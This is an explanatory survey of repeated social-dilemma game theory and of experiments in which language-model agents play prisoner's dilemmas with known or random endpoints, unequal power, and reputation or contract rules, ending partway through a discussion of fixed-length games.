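# Language-model agents in repeated social dilemmas with unequal power or known endpoints

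## What is a repeated social dilemma, and what would concern for a partner change?

In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Fishing fleets that share a stock of cod face one, and so do neighbours who draw on the same well in a drought. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied these dilemmas since the 1950s, mostly by having people play small games with the same structure for money.

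In the last few years, researchers have used language models as players in social dilemmas. A language model is a program that continues text, and people call it an agent when other software describes a situation to it and carries out the action given in its output. Firms have begun to let such agents shop and negotiate for their customers. Affonso (2026) argues in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that how a model deals with other parties then has direct economic consequences for the person it acts for.

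A player may cooperate because cooperating increases its own payoff, or because it cares what happens to its partner. Among equals who expect to meet again, the two motives mostly produce the same moves. They lead to different moves in the last round, or when the partner cannot retaliate, so experimenters vary the endpoint and the balance of power.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to each other. Each cell below gives the row player's points, then the partner's.

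| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs come from the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. Affonso uses them with language models, as do Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*.

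Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. So defecting is better whatever the partner does, and two players who both see this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation payoff (T), the 3 the reward (R), the 1 the punishment (P) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). Most researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. This game meets that condition, because 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

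### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play round after round, and each sees what the other did. Experimenters often end the game by chance, with a fixed continuation probability, δ, that another round follows each one. At δ = 0.95, a game lasts 20 rounds on average, but the players never know during a round whether it is the last.

Repetition gives players something to lose. Take a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. A selfish player who always cooperates with this partner expects

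3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both lines by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P). Since the future looks the same from every round, if cooperating is a good choice in round one, it remains so in later rounds.

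Once δ reaches the threshold, cooperation between selfish players can hold, but it isn't guaranteed. Mutual defection stays stable at every value of δ, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect as well. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. With the payoffs above, opening with cooperation is then worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.6.

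People cooperate more when δ is higher, and the effect grows with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and estimated how often players cooperate in the first round of a game with a smaller temptation than the one above. Raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game. In their fifteenth game, the same change increased it from 20% to 81%.

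People also make plenty of mistakes. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a computer and were told that it followed grim trigger. The payoffs (120, 75, 30 and 15) also give a threshold of 0.5. Players had no doubt about their partner and nobody to be kind to, so they only had to compare δ with 0.5. University students cooperated in the first round 10% of the time at δ = 0.1 and 76% of the time at δ = 0.7, so they did follow the incentive. But only 2% of them made the best choice in every round of every game, and 52% cooperated at least once after they had set off the permanent retaliation, when cooperating could only lose them points. Unprofitable cooperation can therefore come from mistakes rather than kindness.

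### What a known endpoint does

If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, a selfish player defects in round ten because there are no later rounds to protect. In round nine, both players expect this and know that nothing they do will change it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is called backward induction, and it leaves two selfish players with 10 points each instead of the 30 each they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

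The argument assumes that each player is selfish, knows that the other is selfish, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player's selfishness can make cooperation rational. In their model, one player, Column, believes there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. Row is in fact selfish. If Row ever defects where tit-for-tat would have cooperated, Column learns this, and both players defect from then on. So while many rounds remain, a selfish Row does better to keep imitating tit-for-tat, and Column, who also gains from the arrangement, does better to cooperate.

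Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. The limit depends on the probability Column assigns to having a tit-for-tat partner, not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, two purely selfish players therefore cooperate in nearly every round.

The ceiling is very loose. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a one-in-ten chance of tit-for-tat, the formula guarantees cooperation in the equilibria that are best for the players only while more than 63 rounds remain, so it doesn't guarantee any in a ten-round game. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge this looseness with an example in which Row is certain to play tit-for-tat. A selfish Column would then defect only in the last round, but their formula doesn't guarantee cooperation in any of the last ten.

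For a rough calculation over ten rounds, suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, and that one chooses between the same two strategies. Grim trigger earns 30 against grim trigger and 9 against constant defection, while constant defection earns 14 and 10 respectively. Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the partner plays it exceeds one in seventeen.

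Kreps and colleagues also tried a version in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" mutual cooperation. Here too, selfish players can cooperate until the last few rounds, provided that both players have this doubt, though they may also defect from the start. This matters for experiments on motives because the possibility of a partner who likes to cooperate can be enough to make a selfish player behave, for most of the game, as if it liked to cooperate too.

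Uncertainty about the endpoint has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

### How people play games with a last round

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation argument directly and found that it predicted play well. Some subjects played twenty games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner throughout each game. In one variant the partner had a 50% chance of being a tit-for-tat program, and in another a 0.1% chance. A separate group met a new partner every round, so no reputation could form. Cooperation was highest where the program was most likely and lowest in the group that changed partners every round. By the end of the session, players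 in all the ten-round games cooperated more than 60% of the time in round one, stayed above 50% for at least six rounds, and fell below 10% in the last.

Those figures come from a review in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which also reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a large new one. In the new experiment, students at New York University played up to 30 games in a row, each with a new partner. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and players knew the length in advance. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection 39 in both versions of the game. If only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

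The table shows cooperation in the later games (16 to 30). Its second column uses the calculation from the previous section to show, for each version, how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger before playing it oneself is worthwhile.

| Version | Chance needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
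| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Backward induction predicts zeros in both right-hand columns. That is close for the last round but far off for the first, where cooperation follows the chance needed. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made the chance needed the same in the two middle rows, and round-one cooperation in those rows did not differ significantly, even though eight rounds take more steps of reasoning than four. This is evidence against the popular explanation that people cooperate in longer games because they can't think back through so many rounds.

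With practice, people settle on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which they cooperate as long as their partner does, up to some planned round, and defect from then on. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect in round seven is to defect in round six, so the planned round should gradually move earlier. It does, but slowly. In the easy eight-round version, the most common point of breakdown moved one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated much longer sessions, first-round cooperation in that version could still be above 80% after a thousand games.

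Cooperation may collapse at the end because people were cooperating only for gain, but a player who likes to return kindness might also stop in the last round because they expect the partner to stop. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate these explanations, and both found mainly strategic motives. Their own data contain no unconditional cooperators, since even the most cooperative subject defected at least 34 times.

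People differ somewhat, though. In a study by Mao and colleagues, which Embrey and colleagues also review, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40% never defected first, even when this greatly reduced their payoffs.

When a game ends at random, players cannot reason backward from a known last round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games of fixed length with randomly ending games of the same expected length, and found that people cooperated much more in the first round of the randomly ending games.

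### A partner who cannot retaliate

Selfish players cooperate because the others could retaliate if they didn't. Power is asymmetric when players differ in what they are allowed to do, in a way that leaves the weaker ones unable to retaliate effectively. For example, one player might be allowed to move last, after seeing what the others have done, or to take from the others without limit.

The threshold formula shows what happens. The 1 in the earlier calculation is the payoff to which an angry partner can hold a defector down. Replace it with v, whatever the weaker player can actually enforce. A selfish strong player then cooperates only if

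δ ≥ 2 / (5 − v).

The threshold is 0.5 at v = 1. It rises to two thirds if the weaker player can push the stronger one down only to 2 points a round. At v = 3 it reaches 1, and no chance of future rounds is enough to keep a selfish strong player cooperating, because it loses nothing if its partner retaliates. In the extreme case, the weak player has to keep cooperating whatever happens. The strong one then chooses between 3 and 5 points in every round, so a selfish player always has the same reason to defect as it would in a last round.

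Unequal power is a different test from a known endpoint because the players can still expect any number of future rounds. A player may cooperate in a known last round because it failed to think ahead, but it doesn't need to think ahead to see that a powerless partner is unable to retaliate.

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock that regrows unless they take too much. Even a selfish player who has the power to take everything may leave some of the stock so that there is more to harvest next time. Concern for the other players would instead show in how much of the harvest they get to keep, so experimenters need to measure how the harvest is divided as well as whether the stock survives. Experimenters have also studied this kind of power among people, by making one member of a group a "king".

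### Putting a number on concern

Instrumental cooperation is cooperating because it serves one's own goals. All the cooperation by selfish players described so far is instrumental, including nine rounds of tit-for-tat before a defection in the tenth. Terminal concern is caring about another's welfare for its own sake.

A simple way to model terminal concern is to let a player maximise

own payoff + w × partner's payoff,

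where w is the weight on the partner's payoff. It is zero for a purely selfish player and one for a player who counts the partner's points exactly like its own. Adding the weighted term changes the game that the player faces:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

In the last round, there is no future play to influence, so only that round's payoffs matter. If the partner cooperates, the player cooperates only if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, so w, the weight the player puts on the partner's payoff, must be at least 2/3. If the partner defects, the condition is 5w ≥ 1 + w, so w only needs to be at least 1/4.

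A player needs less concern for its partner to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because it gives up less and the partner gains more. Cooperating with a defector means giving up 1 point so that the partner gains 4, while cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 so that the partner gains 3. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect needs to put an intermediate weight on the partner's points, 3/7 or about 0.43.

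Many people say they want to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but no single weight on the partner's payoff makes a player do both in the last round. The weight must reach 2/3 before the player cooperates with a cooperator, and any weight above 1/4 makes the player cooperate with a defector too. Reciprocity, the wish to treat others as they have treated you, is a separate motive that the model leaves out.

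Before the last round, concern makes cooperation easier to sustain. Duffy and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work which showed that altruism lowers the critical continuation probability. With the payoffs used here and a weight of 1/4, the threshold against a grim-trigger partner drops from one half to one third. (Above 1/4 a new complication appears, since a player with that much concern would no longer want to carry out permanent retaliation itself.)

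The next table compares three players. The partner plays grim trigger in the two random-ending rows and cooperates in the rows after them.

| Situation | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 or more, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, δ = 0.8 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Random ending, δ = 0.3 | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Known last round | defects | defects | cooperates |
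| Partner who cannot retaliate | defects | defects | cooperates |

A selfish player should therefore stop cooperating when the future or the threat disappears, while a sufficiently concerned one should continue. The player in the middle column counts each of its partner's points as worth half of one of its own, which is a lot of concern by most people's standards, yet it still defects on a cooperating partner in the last round. A last-round defection against an expected cooperator therefore shows that the weight is at most 2/3, not that it is zero.

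The ceiling also depends on the payoffs. If the temptation were 4 instead of 5, a player who defected on a cooperator would gain 1 point and the partner would lose 3, so a weight of 1/3 would be enough to prevent defection. Two experiments with different payoffs may therefore find that a model cooperates at different rates in the last round, even if its choices imply the same concern for the partner. Inferring a weight from choices also assumes that the player understood the game and was trying to maximise something, which is doubtful for students and more doubtful for language models.

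### How a language model becomes a player

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games described in text, and most later studies follow a similar procedure. Software sends both players a prompt that expresses the payoff table as a few sentences of rules, lists the rounds so far and asks for the next move. When both have answered, the software calculates the scores, adds them to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next round. Akata and colleagues repeated this for ten rounds.

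Every prompt has to include the record of past moves because the model has no memory between calls. Any trust or resentment that seems to build up over a game has to come from that record.

Such a prompt can be short. In one example, Affonso tells the model that it is playing with another player and must choose option J or option F. The prompt also lists the points for each combination, the total number of rounds (ten) and the moves in the six rounds already played. Affonso tested 25 models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on this game and 37 others. The opponent may be a different model, a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, or a copy of the same model, which researchers call self-play.

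Every quantity in the theory therefore becomes a line of text. A known endpoint is a phrase such as "10 rounds total", a continuation probability is a sentence about chance, and unequal power is a rule about who may take what. This makes the conditions easy to vary, but it is also easy to vary two at once. Singh and colleagues compared a fixed game of 50 rounds with one that had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The random version lasts 20 rounds on average, so the two games differ in expected length as well as in whether the players know when the game will end.

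A prompt's wording can also trigger associations from a model's training data, which includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and how one is supposed to play it. Singh and colleagues told their models that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to pick "cooperate" or "defect". Akata and colleagues used the neutral labels F and J to avoid such associations, and Affonso also shuffled the labels. Neutral labels can't hide the game completely, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are themselves well known.

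Students in a laboratory are paid for their points, whereas a model gets nothing for scoring 5. Its "own payoff" is a number in the prompt, and it has a reason to pursue that number only if its training or instructions supply one. Some prompts don't state a goal. Affonso's example gives the points but never says to maximise them, so the model has to infer a goal. A prompt that tells the model to earn as many points for itself as possible in effect instructs it to give its partner's payoff zero weight. If the model then defects in the last round, it may only be following that instruction.

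## Do agents cooperate less when the future matters less?

If agents cooperate because it benefits them, they should cooperate less when another round becomes less likely. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this by setting the chance that the game ends after each round to 10%, 25% or 75%. These termination probabilities correspond to continuation probabilities (δ) of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25.

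The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a selfish player facing grim trigger should cooperate if δ is at least 0.5. Only the 75% condition falls below that threshold. Tit-for-tat is a little easier to exploit, because a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only if δ is at least two thirds, which the 25% condition still satisfies.

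### The tournaments

Each main tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a "suspicious" tit-for-tat that opens by defecting, a player that moves at random, and a Bayesian player that estimates which simple strategy its partner is using and plays the best reply. Every player met every other player, which made 276 matches. Each match ended at random or after 30 rounds.

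The prompt for each move contained the payoffs, the termination probability, up to 20 rounds of history with the current partner, and an instruction to maximise the model's total score. The model wrote a short rationale and then chose C or D.

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested an older and a newer pair of models in the 10% and 25% conditions, but only the newer pair in the 75% condition. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

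| Termination probability | Average rounds | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 63.1% | 80.9% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 4 | 47.3% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 1.3 | not run | not run | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as a selfish player should, cooperating most of the time in the two conditions above the threshold and almost never in the one below it. The experiment tested only three termination probabilities, so it can't show where between 0.25 and 0.75 the model switches. The model may have compared the payoffs, or it may have followed a rougher rule, such as treating a game that will probably end immediately as a single round.

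GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when the termination probability was 75%, the condition that gave it the least reason to cooperate. This may be a result of how the cooperation rate is calculated rather than a response to the incentive. At a termination probability of 75%, three matches in four end after one round, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. In longer matches, a larger share of moves are replies to partners who may have defected. A player that always opens by cooperating and then retaliates against defectors will therefore have a higher cooperation rate in short matches, even if it ignores the termination probability.

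### How the models responded to the previous round

Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, to separate the model's own conduct from its partners'. They call these four rates a strategic fingerprint. Tit-for-tat, for example, would have a rate of 100% after the two outcomes in which its partner cooperated and 0% after the other two.

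| Previous round | GPT-4o-mini, 10% | GPT-4o-mini, 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Only the partner defected | 15.5% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Only the model defected | 33.3% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 12.8% |
| Both defected | 8.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 12.2% |

Both models almost always kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, even at 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower cooperation rate in that condition must therefore come mainly from its opening moves and from rounds after a player had defected. At 75%, Gemini defected after every outcome, including mutual cooperation.

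Payne and Alloui-Cros read the middle rows as evidence that GPT-4o-mini became "even nicer" as the future shortened, while Gemini became more ruthless. The differences between 10% and 25% are weak evidence for this, because the mix of opponents also affects these numbers. In another tournament with a 10% termination probability, the only players were three language models, the Bayesian player and the random one. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 47.3% of the time after a partner had exploited it in that tournament, compared with 15.5% in the main tournament, also at 10%. That difference is ten times the change in this rate when the termination probability rose from 10% to 25%.

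Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in that tournament, was even more forgiving. It cooperated 62.6% of the time after being exploited, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves.

### What the models wrote about the future

The models produced 31,949 rationales. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a 10% sample for whether each rationale mentioned the length of the game and whether it considered the opponent's strategy. The labels agreed in 84% of cases on game length and 87% on the opponent's strategy.

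Among the cases where the labels agreed, the Gemini models mentioned the game's length in 55% of their rationales when the termination probability was 25% and in 99% when it was 75%. At 10%, they cooperated about equally often whether or not they mentioned the length. At 25%, they cooperated 62.5% of the time when they mentioned it and 81.6% when they didn't. The figures for 10% and 25% combine Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the gap at 25% may partly reflect differences between the two models. At 75%, the only Gemini model was 2.5 Flash, which cooperated in one of the 146 cases where it mentioned the length.

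In that one case, the model wrote that a 75% chance of ending gives an expected length of four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. A game would last four rounds on average if it had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, and opening with cooperation would then be sensible. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such errors show that the written reasoning produces the move rather than justifying it afterwards. One example is weak evidence for this, and a model already inclined to cooperate might write a rationale to match. They compared rationales with moves but didn't alter the rationales to see whether the moves changed.

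GPT-4o-mini's rationales show less sign of calculation. In one from the 75% tournament, it mentioned the chance that the game would end but continued to cooperate because cooperation "could foster trust". However, the sample contains only ten usable rationales from GPT-4o-mini in that tournament. It cooperated in all ten cases, and only three of the rationales mention the length of the game.

The other models also misjudged probabilities. Claude 3 Haiku justified defecting by citing the "high probability" that the game would end after any round, when the probability was 10%. A model can thus consider the future in its reasoning and still get the incentive wrong.

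### What happened to each population

After each round of matches, Payne and Alloui-Cros increased the number of copies of successful types. They divided a type's average score per move by the average across types, squared the result and multiplied it by the type's current number of copies. A type with 2 copies that scored 20% above average would go to 2.88, which rounds to 3. They then adjusted the total back to 24 copies and repeated the process until the tournament had run for five phases.

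In the 10% tournament with newer models, GPT-4o-mini grew from two copies to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. The Bayesian player did best, ending with seven copies. In the version with older models, both language models stayed at two.

At 25%, the newer models' population didn't change. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an "equilibrium sweet spot", but rounding may be responsible. Under the formula, a type with two copies gets a third copy only if it scores about 12% above average, so moderate differences in success don't change the population.

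In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o-mini was gone by the third phase, and by the fifth only 16 copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat remained. Most of the original players open by cooperating, so a player that opens by defecting scores 5 points against them, and the match usually ends before they can retaliate. Once the cooperators were gone, the remaining players could earn only about 1 point a round from each other.

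Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.207 in that tournament and GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.171. But GPT-4o-mini's average covers only the two phases it survived, when it could still meet many cooperators.

Each tournament ran only once, which matters most for the populations because early luck can affect every later phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash's collapse in cooperation is based on more than 1,300 moves and is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-4o-mini made only 194 moves in the 75% condition. All the models were also small and cheap for their time, and results from two or three of them don't easily generalize to other models. Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% when 25 models played the same prisoner's dilemma.

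### Concern, habit or poor reasoning?

Gemini 2.5 Flash's play fits instrumental cooperation. It also fits simple obedience to the instruction to maximise its score.

GPT-4o-mini had the same instruction and kept cooperating when doing so cost it points. Could this be concern? Suppose it puts a weight w on its partner's payoff and plays against grim trigger at δ = 0.25. Always cooperating is worth (3 + 3w) / 0.75. If it defects, it gets 5 now, and its partner defects for ever afterwards. A player with w above 1/4 would then prefer to cooperate with this defector, which is worth 5w in each later round. Cooperating from the start is at least as good when

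3 + 3w ≥ 3.75 + 1.25w,

so w must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43.

A player with that much concern would also keep cooperating after its partner defected. GPT-4o-mini usually didn't. In the 75% tournament, it retaliated in five of the six cases where it had to move after being exploited. Six cases are few, but the fingerprints for the longer games show the same pattern. This simple kind of concern therefore explains its opening moves but not its replies to defection.

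A habit of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move would explain both. This is tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, and a model could have picked it up from the many texts that recommend it. It is just as plausible that the model reasons poorly. If it can't work out what a 75% chance of ending implies, it may fall back on the same advice. The tournament can't distinguish between these explanations because both lead to the same moves.

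### One round, and four ways to change the incentive

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with games played only once, with no future rounds. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning before its answer. The newest of these models came out in late 2025.

The models played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0), a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices. The prompt used neutral labels for the actions and told each model to maximise its own total points. A model could assign a probability to each action instead of choosing one, and software then drew the move.

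In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but not obviously out of kindness. In some cases its reasoning correctly identified defection as the better move whatever the partner did, but it still randomised to "stay unpredictable". The resulting cooperation came from a mistake, but a researcher who saw only the moves could take it for concern for the partner.

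Cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2. A player who defects in a single round therefore acts as if a point for the partner were worth no more than half a point for itself. But the prompt asked for selfish play, so the baseline is little evidence of what the newer models would do without that instruction.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways, each of which can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

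- **Repetition:** the same partners meet again, with a continuation probability of 0.8, and see each other's last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each sees the other's recent record. One version also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. It might cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
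- **Contracts:** players may agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay its partner 2 points, for example, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them.

The next table gives the results. The prisoner's dilemma column shows cooperation rates calculated from average payoffs. Each cooperative move adds one point to the pair's total, so the average payoff per player is 1 plus the cooperation rate. The last column shows payoffs across all four games on a scale from 0%, what players earn if everyone defects, to 100%, what they earn if everyone cooperates.

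| Rules | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share of the possible gain, all games |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 10% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% |

This is strong evidence that cooperation by these models follows incentives. The same models, with the same goal, went from almost no cooperation to a great deal when the rules made cooperation in their interest. Contracts had the largest effect across the four games, and they can make cooperation the better choice without requiring a model to predict what its partner will do later. The models' written reasoning also supports this. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the rationales, and it most often found arguments about the model's own payoff and about the best reply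 to a rational opponent.

### Continuation probabilities above the threshold

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperation rates below again follow from the average payoffs.

| Continuation probability | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record only | Reputation, with earlier partners' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
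| 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |

Tewolde and colleagues describe cooperation with a fixed partner as insensitive to the continuation probability, and note that Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. A literature review in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) likewise reports that language models cooperate a lot and, unlike people, hardly respond to the continuation probability.

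But insensitivity in this range is what one would expect from a selfish player. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold against grim trigger is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 0.5, and all three values lie above it. Even a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect needs only two thirds. The single round is in effect a continuation probability of zero, and there cooperation was 10%. So the models cooperated above the threshold and defected below it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the tournaments. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the prompt for repeated games also tells the model that its moves may influence its partner.)

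Tests that give the future less weight are more informative. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents played a donation game, in which a player can give up some points so that another gains. The experiment compared discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. A discount factor shrinks the value of each later round and has the same effect on a payoff-maximiser as a continuation probability. At 0.1, a reward in the next round is worth a tenth of the same reward now. Cooperation rose with the factor for most models, particularly for those trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-V3.1, in its thinking mode, referred to the factor when explaining its choices.

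What the players know about the future matters as much as how long the game lasts. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged cooperation against backward induction, even though nobody had told the models when the game would end. The paper has since corrected this error.

### Partners who change every round

Under the reputation rules, cooperation was higher at a continuation probability of 0.7 than at 0.9, even though a higher probability gives agents more incentive to cooperate. Part of this may be an artefact of scoring. Tewolde and colleagues ran games for a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main experiments, and gave later rounds less weight according to the stated probability instead of ending games at random. The first round therefore counts for about 30% of the result at 0.7 but for little more than 10% at 0.9. If models cooperate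 at first and then stop, the weighted average is higher at 0.7 even if they behave the same way at both probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that agents stop cooperating. Under these rules, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

Timing may explain why a good record counts for less than no record. Partners have no record only in the first round, and by the time a model meets a partner with a good record, it may already have met defectors. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative players can spoil everyone's later interactions in this way, and that free-riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing. A wish to protect one's reputation or reward kindness doesn't explain the difference. Neither does a fixed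 weight on the partner's payoff, because a model that cooperates gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2, whoever the partner is.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared human players with small open-source models in repeated games where partners either stayed the same or changed. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, who could reward or punish them later. Most of the models either cooperated a lot in both settings or cooperated more when partners changed. Cooperating equally in both settings could come from concern for the partner or from habit. Cooperating more when partners change is harder to explain by incentives or concern, and suggests that these models had not understood how changing partners affects the game.

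## What happens when agents know which round is the last?

Backward induction implies that selfish players who know which round is the last will defect from the first round. In practice, people often cooperate at first and defect near the end. Language models might do either, or ignore the endpoint.

### GPT-4 in games of ten rounds

Akata and colleagues say the players in their ten-round games know the number of rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and its partner got nothing. The 2025 journal version added Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B to the GPT models in the 2023 preprint.

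GPT-4 cooperated at first but stopped for good once its partner defected, even when the partner was a simple program that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. Changing the labels or the order of the options made little difference. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

Akata and colleagues point out that continual defection is the equilibrium in a game of known length. But GPT-4 can't have chosen to defect by reasoning back from round ten, because then it would have defected in round one as well. Defecting against this program also earns more points whether or not the game has a known end, because the program cooperates from round two onwards regardless of what GPT-4 does. In each of those rounds, GPT-4 earns 10 points by defecting and 8 by cooperating.

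In further experiments that tested the last round directly, GPT-4 didn't adjust its play there. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may lack a mechanism for backward induction, but the failure is more basic, since defecting in the last round only requires noticing that it is the last.

Concern for the partner doesn't explain GPT-4's play well either. In one variant, the prompt revealed that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round. Each defection against a cooperating partner raised GPT-4's score by 2 points and lowered the partner's by 8. A player who understands this and still defects values the partner's payoff at most 1/4 as much as its own. A player with so little concern should also defect against a cooperative partner in the last round.

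### Games of fixed length and games ended by dice

A better test compares known and uncertain endings in games of the same expected length. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, did this by using six language models to repeat an experiment Dal Bó had run with students. In some sessions, the prompt gave the number of rounds (one, two or four). In others, a simulated die roll after each round determined whether the game continued, with continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, which also give one, two and four rounds on average.

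Each session had 24 players, made up of four copies of each model, and every player met four different partners in each condition. The prompt asked the model to play a student at UCLA who would earn a dollar for every 200 points, and to give a reason before choosing. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10. With these payoffs, a selfish player facing grim trigger does better by cooperating only if the continuation probability is above 0.54, so selfish players could sustain cooperation at 0.75 but not at 0.5.

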